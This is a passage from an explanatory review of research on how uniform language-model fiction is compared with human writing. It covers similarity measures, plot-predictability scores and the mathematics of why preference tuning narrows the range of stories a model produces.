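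Russell and colleagues measured both kinds of difference by treating each story's answers as the coordinates of a point in space. A typical model's average position was 6.6 units from the human average but only 4.3 units from another model's. Even the model closest to the human average was 6.2 units from it, further than the 6.0 units between the two least similar models. On average, then, stories by these models, which come from five companies in the United States and China, are more like one another than like stories by people.

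Human stories were also about a fifth more spread out than a typical model's. Their mean distance from their own average position was 33.2, compared with 27.4 for the model's stories.

These spreads are much larger than the gap of 6.6 because they add up many small differences. The answers translate into roughly a thousand coordinates, each scaled so that a typical deviation is about 1. A story that deviates by 1 on every coordinate is √1000, or about 32, from the average. Stories vary far less than that along the single line that joins the human average to the models' average, which is why a classifier can separate the groups.

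The comparison of spreads is between the work of many human authors and the work of a single model. This is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if everybody started using GPT-5.4 to write fiction, because its stories would replace those of many authors. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 has a narrower range than an individual writer. Ten thousand stories by one novelist might well be more alike than ten thousand by GPT-5.4. However, each prompt gave the model an idea from a different human author, and without those 10,272 ideas the models' stories would probably have been much less varied.

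The higher rarity scores of the human stories are less secure evidence of their variety. Russell and colleagues defined a story's rarity as its average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours,

r(x) = (1/25) Σ d(x, x_k)

where x_k is the kth nearest story and d is the distance to it. The pool of possible neighbours contained five model stories for every human one. If people and models occupy different regions, a model story will have more close neighbours simply because there are more model stories, even if both groups are equally varied. The measurement of spread avoids this problem, since it compares each group with its own average.

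Models wrote some very unusual stories, but less often than people did. Of the rarest 1% of stories in the test, 42 were by people and 41 were by models. The test included 1,377 human stories and 6,885 model stories, so about 3% of the human stories were that rare, compared with 0.6% of the model stories.

The models also differed from each other. A classifier using the answers to the 257 questions identified which of the five models, or a human, had written a story with a score of 68%, where guessing would give about 17%. Gossip drives the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories and in 44–55% of those from the other sources. Events escalate less in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories than in those from any other source. Gemini 3 Flash writes the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories set in oppressive places. GPT-4's cheerful film plots may therefore be a poor guide to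 newer models, although the two studies' prompts differed too much to establish a trend.

### Heroes who change and endings that close

A story's form includes the kinds of characters in it, as Propp recognised when he listed seven roles. The novelist E. M. Forster divided characters into flat and round, but this division is hard to apply consistently, so *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses eight more specific pairs. It classifies protagonists by, for example, whether they are coherent or contradictory, whether they change or stay the same, and whether their stories are resolved or left open.

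The study used 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, split equally among domestic stories, romance, suspense, and science fiction or fantasy. Llama 3.3 70B inferred a prompt from each story, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. The same Llama model then classified the protagonists. The eight models, which were GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and Mistral, were small or are now old.

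Models and people were much alike on several of the pairs. Both nearly always wrote protagonists who are coherent, whose inner life is clear to the reader, and whose personality is full enough to seem complete. Both also varied their protagonists by genre in similar ways.

The clearest difference was in the endings. Most human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved, while most model stories resolved everything. Model protagonists were also more likely to change, to be exaggerated or idealised, and to stand for an idea. Brei and colleagues suspect these traits go together because a character who learns something is a convenient way to deliver a moral. StoryScope also found that model narrators comment on the theme more often and that human writers are more comfortable with ambiguous endings.

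The classifier was more reliable on the differences than on the similarities. Brei and colleagues checked it against 100 stories that people had labelled. It scored 84% on whether a protagonist changes and 75% on whether the story is resolved, but 57% on whether the character seems complete. People judged 97 of the 100 protagonists coherent, and the classifier judged 96 coherent, but a program that always answered "coherent" would have been right 97 times. The classifier can confirm that contradictory protagonists are unusual in both groups, but it would easily miss a few in the human stories.

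Models with at least 14 billion parameters wrote much the same kinds of protagonist as smaller ones, apart from somewhat fewer exaggerated characters. The same prompt evidently produced both resolved and unresolved endings. Brei and colleagues had most of the models write three stories from each prompt, and report that only 3% of prompts gave the same result every time on whether the protagonist's story was resolved. Three independent answers to a yes-or-no question would all agree at least 25% of the time by chance, so the 3% figure presumably pools stories from several models.

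Newer models may write more varied relationships between characters than older ones did. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, mapped which characters were connected, and whether they were on good terms, in more than 1,200 stories. The models they studied were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. Russell and colleagues summarise the finding as AI fiction having simpler social structures, but in their own later sample, GPT-5.4 used ensembles of characters about as much as human writers did.

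### Archetypes or habits?

A model that can use any plot may still focus on other parts of a story. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a shuffled list of 200 possible requirements for a story, 50 each on events, characters, setting and style. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, and one each from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In the main version of the task, they had to pick 20 requirements.

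Over 2,880 runs, the models picked requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. A typical set of 20 had about seven on style, five on setting, four on events and four on characters. When the instructions asked for unconventional work, the models picked requirements about setting 36% more often, those about events 19% less often and those about characters 29% less often. Asked for creativity, they chose a stranger place more often than a stranger plot. The story about Elias also combines an exotic place with a familiar plot.

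GPT-4.1 picked style 11% less often when Jung and colleagues asked for the requirements that would be easiest to carry out than when they asked for those that would make the best story. This suggests that the models didn't choose style just because it is easy to write. But no human writers did the task, and novelists might also choose style first, especially if they think plots are few and familiar. No one checked whether the models' choices predict the stories they write, either.

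Even allowing for each study's weaknesses, models fairly clearly use story forms less evenly than people do. But they are not confined to the classical archetypes. GPT-4 could write an Oedipus arc about two times in three when asked. Most of the habits that set model stories apart are either narrower or broader than the plots on Booker's list. Reviving a small town with a festival, for example, is one of thousands of ways to tell a homecoming story. The broader habits don't depend on the plot, since a writer can explain the theme, leave out subplots and settle every question about the hero in a quest, a comedy or a tragedy, or do none of these things.

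Archetypes that have supposedly lasted for thousands of years also can't explain why GPT-5.4 relies on gossip more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does. They do little to explain the habits that all five models in StoryScope share, because the human writers in that sample should be subject to the same archetypes but show those habits much less often.

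## How alike are the stories that models write from the same prompt?

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write the rest 100 times. None of the endings resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 endings mention a bakery as a landmark.

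Each of these endings is a sensible way to finish the scene. Xu and colleagues think studies of models' creativity get conflicting results because a plot can seem inventive to someone new to a model's stories but banal to someone who has read many of them.

### Scoring a plot by its echoes

They devised the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") to measure this kind of repetition. Scoring a story takes four steps.

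1. Cut the story into segments of about 50 words.
2. Give a model the first segment and have it write 20 continuations. Do the same with the first two segments, the first three, and so on.
3. For each segment of the original story, ask GPT-4 whether each continuation from an earlier point contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring details such as names. The share of continuations that do is the echo rate.
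4. Combine the echo rates into a score for the segment.

The score of segment i is

SG_i = −Σ λ^j log p_ij / Σ λ^j

where p_ij is the echo rate among continuations that start after segment j, and both sums run over every j before i. The constant λ is 0.9, so echoes from short openings count for more. If a model comes up with an event after seeing only the first few lines, the event is more predictable than one it reaches after reading most of the story.

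In one story by GPT-4, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota crashed into a lamp post with an unconscious driver inside, and later visits a physicist's laboratory. The driver gets a lower score than the laboratory because the driver turned up in many continuations that started from the opening lines, while the laboratory appeared only in those that started much later.

Xu and colleagues scored stories from 50 prompts on a Reddit short-fiction forum and 50 television episode summaries, along with stories GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same starting points. The human stories scored significantly higher in both sets. The models' stories were also more likely to follow a surprising segment with a predictable one, often because they resolved the plot too quickly.

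The score has some validity as a measure of surprise. Four people rated how surprising they found 159 segments of LLaMA-3's stories, and their average ratings correlated with the scores at 0.55. GPT-4's judgments of whether two pieces of plot were similar matched people's judgments much better than word overlap did, though that test used only 20 pairs.

The size of the gap between people and models is harder to interpret. The highest scores in the paper are 13.82, which is the negative logarithm of one in a million, so an echo rate of zero evidently counts as one in a million. A segment scores 3.0 if it appears in one of 20 continuations and 13.8 if it appears in none, so an average score mostly reflects how many segments had no echo.

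The human scores also don't measure how much human stories vary. Each prompt had only one human story, which the method compared with continuations by a model. A high score shows that the model rarely came up with what the person wrote. If a thousand people had written the same story, and no model ever did, that story would still get the top score.

### Two people and ten models

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* fills this gap by using two human stories for each of 44 prompts. The prompts and stories come from the same Reddit forum, where some users post story ideas and others write them up. The two stories for each prompt are 200 to 300 words long and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have read the other's story first. Ten models then wrote two stories each from every prompt. Four were leading models of early 2026, including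 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, three were open models with around 30 billion parameters, and three were successive versions of a small OLMo model.

Judges read three stories written from the same prompt and decided which of two was more similar to the third. They compared themes, courses of events and outcomes, and ignored style, names and setting, so most of the resemblance between two lighthouse stories would not have counted. Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86.

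| First story by | Candidates | Judges' choice | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model or a person | The same model, 100% | 7 |
| A model | Another model or a person | The other model, 91.1% | 28 |
| A model | The same model or another | The same model, 88.9% | 18 |
| A person | Another person or a model | The model, 72.7% | 11 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it means a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. But it rests on 11 triplets, and the judges found the model's story closer in eight of them. Eleven tosses of a fair coin would give at least eight heads about 11% of the time.

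The researchers therefore automated the judging. GPT-5 summarised the theme, events and outcome of each story, and a second program measured how similar the summaries were. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. Over 53,240 triplets, it produced the self-similarity scores mentioned earlier: 30.8% for people and 80–90% for most models. The exceptions were Kimi K2.5, at 73.9%, and the small OLMo models, one of which scored 62.6%, the lowest of any model.

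Each percentage is the share of comparisons in which the judge matched a model's story with another by the same model, or a person's story with one by another person, rather than with a story from a different source. A figure of 80–90% therefore doesn't mean that a model's stories are 80–90% identical. If people and models wrote interchangeable stories, every figure would be about 50%. The human figure is well below that, which confirms the last row of the table on a much larger sample.

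### Why a model's story can be closer to yours than mine is

It may seem odd that human stories are closer to models' stories than to each other, but this is what we should expect if models write average stories. Imagine each story as a point, with similar stories close together. Let R be the typical distance of human stories from their centre, r the typical distance of a model's stories from theirs, and b the distance between the two centres. The average squared distances are

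two human stories: 2R²

a human story and a model's: R² + r² + b²

two stories by the model: 2r²

So the model's story is closer on average whenever r² + b² is less than R². For example, with R = 10, r = 6 and b = 5, two human stories are typically 14.1 apart, a human story and a model story are 12.7 apart, and two model stories are 8.5 apart. The distances Russell and colleagues measured for StoryScope also satisfy this condition.

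A model could therefore match people's stories quite well without imitating anyone in particular. If it mostly makes common choices, its story will share something with nearly every human story. Stories by two people who each make unusual choices will have less in common.

The researchers reached a similar conclusion when they had GPT-5 judge the stories directly and kept only its most confident decisions. When GPT-5 chose between another human story and one from the four leading models, it matched a human story with the other human story only 6.8% of the time. The figure rose to 21.6% with the mid-sized models and 50% with the small OLMo models. The researchers infer that models converge on a generic story near the middle of what people write as they get larger and receive more post-training. The small models' stories were also very similar to one another, but less like people's. However,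 the three groups differ in more than size and training, and keeping only confident decisions favours easy cases.

Readers had already selected the human stories, each of which had at least 100 upvotes. If pleasing readers required telling the usual story, these stories should have been very similar, but they were less alike than any model's. The study has no unpopular stories for comparison, so readers' votes may have removed some variety, and upvotes also depend on how many people saw a prompt. Even so, much more variety remained than the models produced, which weakens the claim that a model's stories are alike because readers like only a few kinds.

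### Do different models write the same things?

Switching from LLaMA-3 to GPT-4 would probably add little variety, because the two models came up with much the same events. Xu and colleagues took 40 of LLaMA-3's stories and looked for echoes of them in continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, compared with a gap of more than 6 between LLaMA-3's stories and people's.

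Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for convergence across more than 70 models. They used 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for mottos, explanations and advertising copy, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. To compare the answers they used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

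cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phrases with "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases, and two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

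In the paper's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a map of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw one large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and also obtained answers from 43 of the original ones. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the original answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Of the new ones, 80.5% mentioned a river. They conclude that there is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

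Their correction to the description is convincing, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. Some models answered with a list of metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, meaning that the answers had the same entropy as an even spread over fewer than two metaphors.

We also don't know whether people's answers would vary more. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would also give the same answer. They tried to collect human answers to three prompts but left them out because they suspected that a model had written most of them.

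Models remain distinguishable even when they give similar answers. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers from 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if the models had nothing in common, and about 22 if they were interchangeable.

Models can share some habits in poetry and not others. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) examines more than 1.1 million poems that 16 open models wrote in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems. But "plea" appeared in 26–53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on the model's size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's poems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. One in six poems by Mistral's models started with "in twilight's hush".

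The poems also show that a model may repeat itself even when it can produce more variety. Every model used at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. But the most common 1% of each model's pairs made up 31–50% of all its rhymes. Someone who asked for ten poems would see the common rhymes and might reasonably conclude that the model couldn't produce any others.

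In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up only 12% of the rhymes. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the models and humans, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total. Matthews and Hamilton treat the human poems as only an approximate baseline.

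### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University, gave two sets of prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object such as a shoe or a hammer. The other was the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers by models from different companies.

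On the test with objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the more varied requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models weren't distorting the result, Patel and colleagues redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

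The direction therefore seems reliable for these prompts, but the cause isn't clear. The study treated a model's whole list of uses for an object as one text. If newer models write longer lists or format them in a more standard way, the lists could become more similar even if the ideas don't. Patel and colleagues leave tests of answer length to future work. They also collected only one answer per prompt from each model and had few models to compare in the earliest groups.

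Neither set of prompts was mainly about stories, so the study provides little evidence about whether plots are converging. The two results differ so much in size that we can't safely assume a third kind of task would behave like either. At the slower rate, models would take a very long time to become noticeably more alike.

### How much of the likeness comes from the prompt?

Some similarity between answers to the same prompt is inevitable. For example, two people who write about a Toyota from the future will both mention a car. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that *Artificial Hivemind* didn't allow for this, because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a more relevant baseline, which is how similar answers to the same prompt are when they use different ideas, such as time as a river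 and time as a thief.

| Pairs of model answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas | – | at least 61% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question. But pairs of answers to the same prompt passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so models also repeat ideas. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison across prompts as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

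Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, examined the same problem in fiction, using 51,240 of the model stories from StoryScope and 213 questions about how each story works. The study compares stories that different models wrote from the same prompt with stories they wrote from similar prompts, using the index

(D_similar − D_same) / D_similar

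where D is the average distance between two stories' answers to the questions. The result was 0.409, so stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer together than stories from similar ones.

This figure depends heavily on how similar the other prompts are. When the study used only the closest match for each prompt, and only the 690 prompts with a very close match, the index fell to 0.250. The figure also depends on who answers the questions. Sedaghat Payam reviewed and recoded 14 features in 400 stories, starting from labels suggested by an AI system. For those stories and features, the index was 0.380 with the original answers and 0.187 with the new ones.

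The two sets of answers agreed in 85.5% of stories on the grammatical person of the narration, but in only 34.5% on how fully the ending resolves the plot. A single reviewer is not enough to establish which set is better, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about StoryScope's finer comparisons, such as those between endings.

The index measures how much a shared prompt brings stories together. As Sedaghat Payam acknowledges, it doesn't show that models tend to converge. Human writers would almost certainly get a positive score too. A low score wouldn't show variety either, because models that ignored their prompts and always wrote minor variations on one lighthouse story would score about zero. Their stories would be equally similar whether or not the prompts matched.

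Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led people to write more distinctive stories tended to do the same for models, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for LLaMA-3.

We can separate a model's habits from the effect of the prompt by giving people the same prompt or giving models different ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* did both. People's stories varied much more than the models' stories from the same prompts, so the prompts can't account for the difference. In a further test, GPT-5 had to match a model's story with either a person's story or another model-written story, with all three written from different prompts. It chose the person's story up to 31.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.9% when the prompts were the same. Sharing a prompt evidently made the models' stories look more alike, but even without a shared prompt, they resembled each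 other more than they resembled people's stories.

### Counting only the good stories

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference tuning made stories more diverse, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared base Llama models with versions that had been through SFT or preference tuning, using 32 stories for each of 100 prompts from the same Reddit forum.

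Their main measure counts only differences between good stories. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories is then

d = V₁ × V₂ × (1 − S)

where V₁ and V₂ are their quality ratings and S is their similarity. Suppose a base model writes stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1. The distance between two of them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.08. If a tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5, the distance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32. On this measure the tuned model is four times as diverse, although its stories are much more alike.

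Shypula and colleagues also reported diversity without the quality ratings, and the result depends on what counts as a difference. The figures below are effect sizes in standard deviations, and a positive number means the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

| What counts as different | Compared with base models | Compared with SFT models |
|---|---|---|
| Themes and ideas | −4.58 | −2.39 |
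| Wording | +1.34 | +1.48 |
| Themes and ideas, weighted by quality | +1.53 | +1.54 |

So the study doesn't contradict the others about whether tuned models repeat their ideas. The stories became more similar in theme, but also more varied in wording and better written, and the improvement in quality outweighed the loss of thematic variety.

Weighting by quality makes sense for someone who wants several usable stories, because a base model's output is often incoherent. The researchers who compared two people with ten models left out the OLMo base model for that reason. But the weighted score doesn't show whether a model's good stories are alike, since better writing raises it even if the plots stay the same. Shypula and colleagues examined whether good outputs were alike for computer programs, where they could test whether each one ran. Among programs that worked, those from preference-tuned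 models were more often duplicates than those from SFT models.

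## What does tuning on human approval do to a model's range of stories?

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models repeat their themes more than the base models they came from, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Preference tuning is the stage of training most like selection by readers, because people compare answers and the kinds they prefer become more common. If reader interest makes models derivative, the effect should appear at this stage.

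### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model, which learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers, gives every answer y a score r(y). Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, raters split evenly. If A scores 0.4 higher, about 60% of them prefer it.

Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards. If they did nothing else, the best strategy would be to write the highest-scoring story every time, even if it were only slightly ahead of the next. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this collapse as unavoidable. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives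 for most current methods, including DPO, they look for the tuned model q with the highest value of

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − b Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

where p(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, and b is the weight of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

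### What the best tuned model looks like

We can find the best q exactly. Define a new distribution

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = b log(q*(y) / p(y)) + b log Z. If we put that into J(q), the terms with p(y) cancel and leave

J(q) = b log Z − b Σ q(y) log( q(y) / q*(y) )

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum is the KL divergence between q and q*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. So the best tuned model is q*, which writes y with probability proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/b).

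For any two stories A and B, this means that

q*(A) / q*(B) = p(A) / p(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / b)

Suppose a starting model writes lighthouse stories and dragon stories equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the lighthouse. The outcome depends on b:

| Penalty weight b | Lighthouse | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

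When b is 1, the model writes the two stories in the same proportions as raters prefer them. When b is 0.1, the 40% of raters who wanted a dragon almost never get one. A mild majority preference is therefore enough for tuning to produce narrow output, even if readers' tastes aren't narrow.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out a more extreme case. With b at 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap means only 52.5% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. They conclude that the objective itself often favours collapse, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training.

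*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. It does, but a story with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and says the penalty only opposes that pressure.

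The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real training can end up elsewhere. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either "1" or "2" and gave both the same reward. Under the formula, equal rewards should leave the starting proportions unchanged. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but a run that settled on 2 reversed that preference, which the formula can't explain. Training evidently removes some variety that the objective would have kept.

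In a more realistic test, they tuned another small model with a reward model and gave it creative questions. Under two standard algorithms, the answers became about an eighth less diverse in meaning but at least a fifth more varied in wording. The number of functionally distinct answers barely changed. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in stories, and it is far milder than a ratio of 10^43 would suggest.

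### Raters who prefer the familiar

So far the raters have had some reason to prefer the lighthouse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that variety would shrink even if raters thought all the stories equally good. They cite research in psychology showing that people like what they have met before, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call the resulting preference typicality bias, and model it by splitting the reward into two parts,

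r(y) = t(y) + a log p(y)

where t(y) is the real quality of the answer and a is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability p(y) stands in for how typical the text is, and the derivation treats the base model as the starting model. Since exp(a log p(y) / b) equals p(y) raised to the power a/b, the tuned probability is now proportional to

p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(t(y) / b)

Any positive bias makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If a is twice b, the exponent is 3. Suppose a model writes four kinds of story, all equally good:

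| Kind of story | Share before | Share cubed | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
| Homecoming | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| Dragon | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| Divorce | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

The entropy falls from about 1.85 bits to 1.28, and the chance that two stories are of the same kind rises from 30% to 49%. In a hundred stories, a reader would expect ten about divorce before tuning and one afterwards, although no rater objected to divorce as a subject.

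Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. They measured predictability with two large base models, which gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 for a. An answer one standard deviation more predictable had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In a second test, on four sets of preference data, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52–62% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of those sets, so not all of this is evidence about human preferences.

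Matching on correctness doesn't rule out other differences in quality. A clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, so raters may be rewarding clarity rather than predictability. HelpSteer also isn't a collection of fiction, and a story has no correctness rating to match on.

A bigger problem with using these estimates to explain why stories are so alike is that the exponent depends on the log probability of the whole text, but the study measured the average per token. For a story of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.00057 on the total. If b is 0.1, the exponent is then 1.006 instead of 6.7, and the sharpening would be too slight to notice. If b is 0.001, the exponent is 1.57. The bias could have a larger effect if raters respond to familiar ideas as well as predictable words, but nobody has measured that for stories. Typicality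 bias is probably real, but how much of the sameness it causes is unknown.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* reports that changing the sampling settings made the stories of untuned models less alike but had little effect on preference-tuned models. This suggests that tuning does more than raise probabilities to a power, because users could undo much of that by raising the temperature.

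Song describes a shift from human raters to language models, which are cheaper and more consistent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that these judges also favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Its experiments suggest that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. This is mildly reassuring, because it gives no sign that judges will become narrower with each generation of tuned models. The paper also cites work showing that the quality of generated text falls when the text is either very improbable or very probable. A sensible rater should therefore stop rewarding predictability at some point, whereas the term a log p(y) keeps rising as text becomes more predictable.

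### Do people prefer kitsch?

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller argue that language models produce kitsch, meaning work that has the surface features of art but aims at mass appeal. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they expect kitsch to rely on stock emotions and a competent but conventional style. They think pretraining supplies the conventional style, and call RLHF "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal".

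Researchers had GPT-4o reduce ten prize-winning stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long, to premises, then write a new story from each premise alone. In one original, a drunk father stands in a children's playground screaming his daughter's name. In GPT-4o's version, the father has a bottle of whiskey and his dead daughter's stuffed lion, and he feels a faint resolve to change.

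The 101 raters in the main study didn't know where the stories came from. In an earlier pilot, raters had split almost evenly over which story in a pair was kitschier, largely because they meant different things by the word. In the main study each rater therefore chose a definition first:

| Definition of kitsch | Found the model's story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% |
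| Niche taste | 42.2% |
| Bad art | 31.8% |

The first two definitions are close to the academic ones. Raters tended to enjoy the model's stories more whichever definition they chose, and picked them in 67% of comparisons overall. Raters who defined kitsch as easy reading picked the model's story 80% of the time when they found it the kitschier of the two, and 52% of the time when they didn't.

This supports an important part of the pessimist's case, that ordinary readers often pick the more conventional of two stories. It is weaker evidence about the role of tuning, because Klinge and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, with no base model for comparison, and so can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of pretraining. Their method may also have encouraged kitsch. The premise for the story about the father asks for "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", and many human writers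 would respond to that with something sentimental.

### Nobody gets to the hundredth lighthouse

Raters in the kitsch study judged five pairs each on average, too few for them to tire of GPT-4o. Preference tuning has the same limitation on a much larger scale.

Researchers have described tuning and natural selection with the same equations. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) mentions replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a type spreads when its fitness is above average. If reward replaces fitness and nothing opposes it, the highest-scoring type takes over.

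In a market, readers can tire of a story form as it becomes common, which lowers its fitness. But a reward model gives a lighthouse story the same score whether it is the first or the hundredth. The average reward, Σ q(y) r(y), adds up individual scores, so a hundred copies of a story that scores 0.9 get a higher average reward than a hundred different stories that average 0.8, even though readers would prefer the different stories.

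Comparing several stories during training doesn't necessarily preserve variety. GRPO, one of the methods Song describes, generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. But it scores each answer separately, so ten good lighthouse stories in one group aren't penalized for being alike.

One part of the objective does depend on the whole range of answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that the penalty splits into two terms:

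−b Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) = b H(q) + b Σ q(y) log p(y)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, so the first term rewards variety and works a little like satiation. The second term rewards text that is likely under the starting model, as biased raters do. The raters' weight a adds to the b already on this term, so the exponent is (a + b)/b.

But b is often small, and this entropy measures the variety of texts rather than ideas. A model can increase it by describing the same lighthouse in many ways. This may be one reason why tuned models can vary their wording while repeating their themes.

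Developers could reward variety directly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes diversity within a group of stories the main goal of training and treats quality as a minimum requirement. *Creative Priming* (2026) lists several other methods that reward a collection of answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use a very simple form of satiation that leaves the model unchanged. They count the names in its stories and make a name less likely to be chosen the more often it has appeared. Approval and variety are therefore compatible, but rewarding approval of one story at a time gives a model no incentive to produce variety.

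This may not matter to someone who wants a single bedtime story. They get a story that most people would have chosen, and they won't see the stories everyone else gets.

### Supervised fine-tuning can err in either direction

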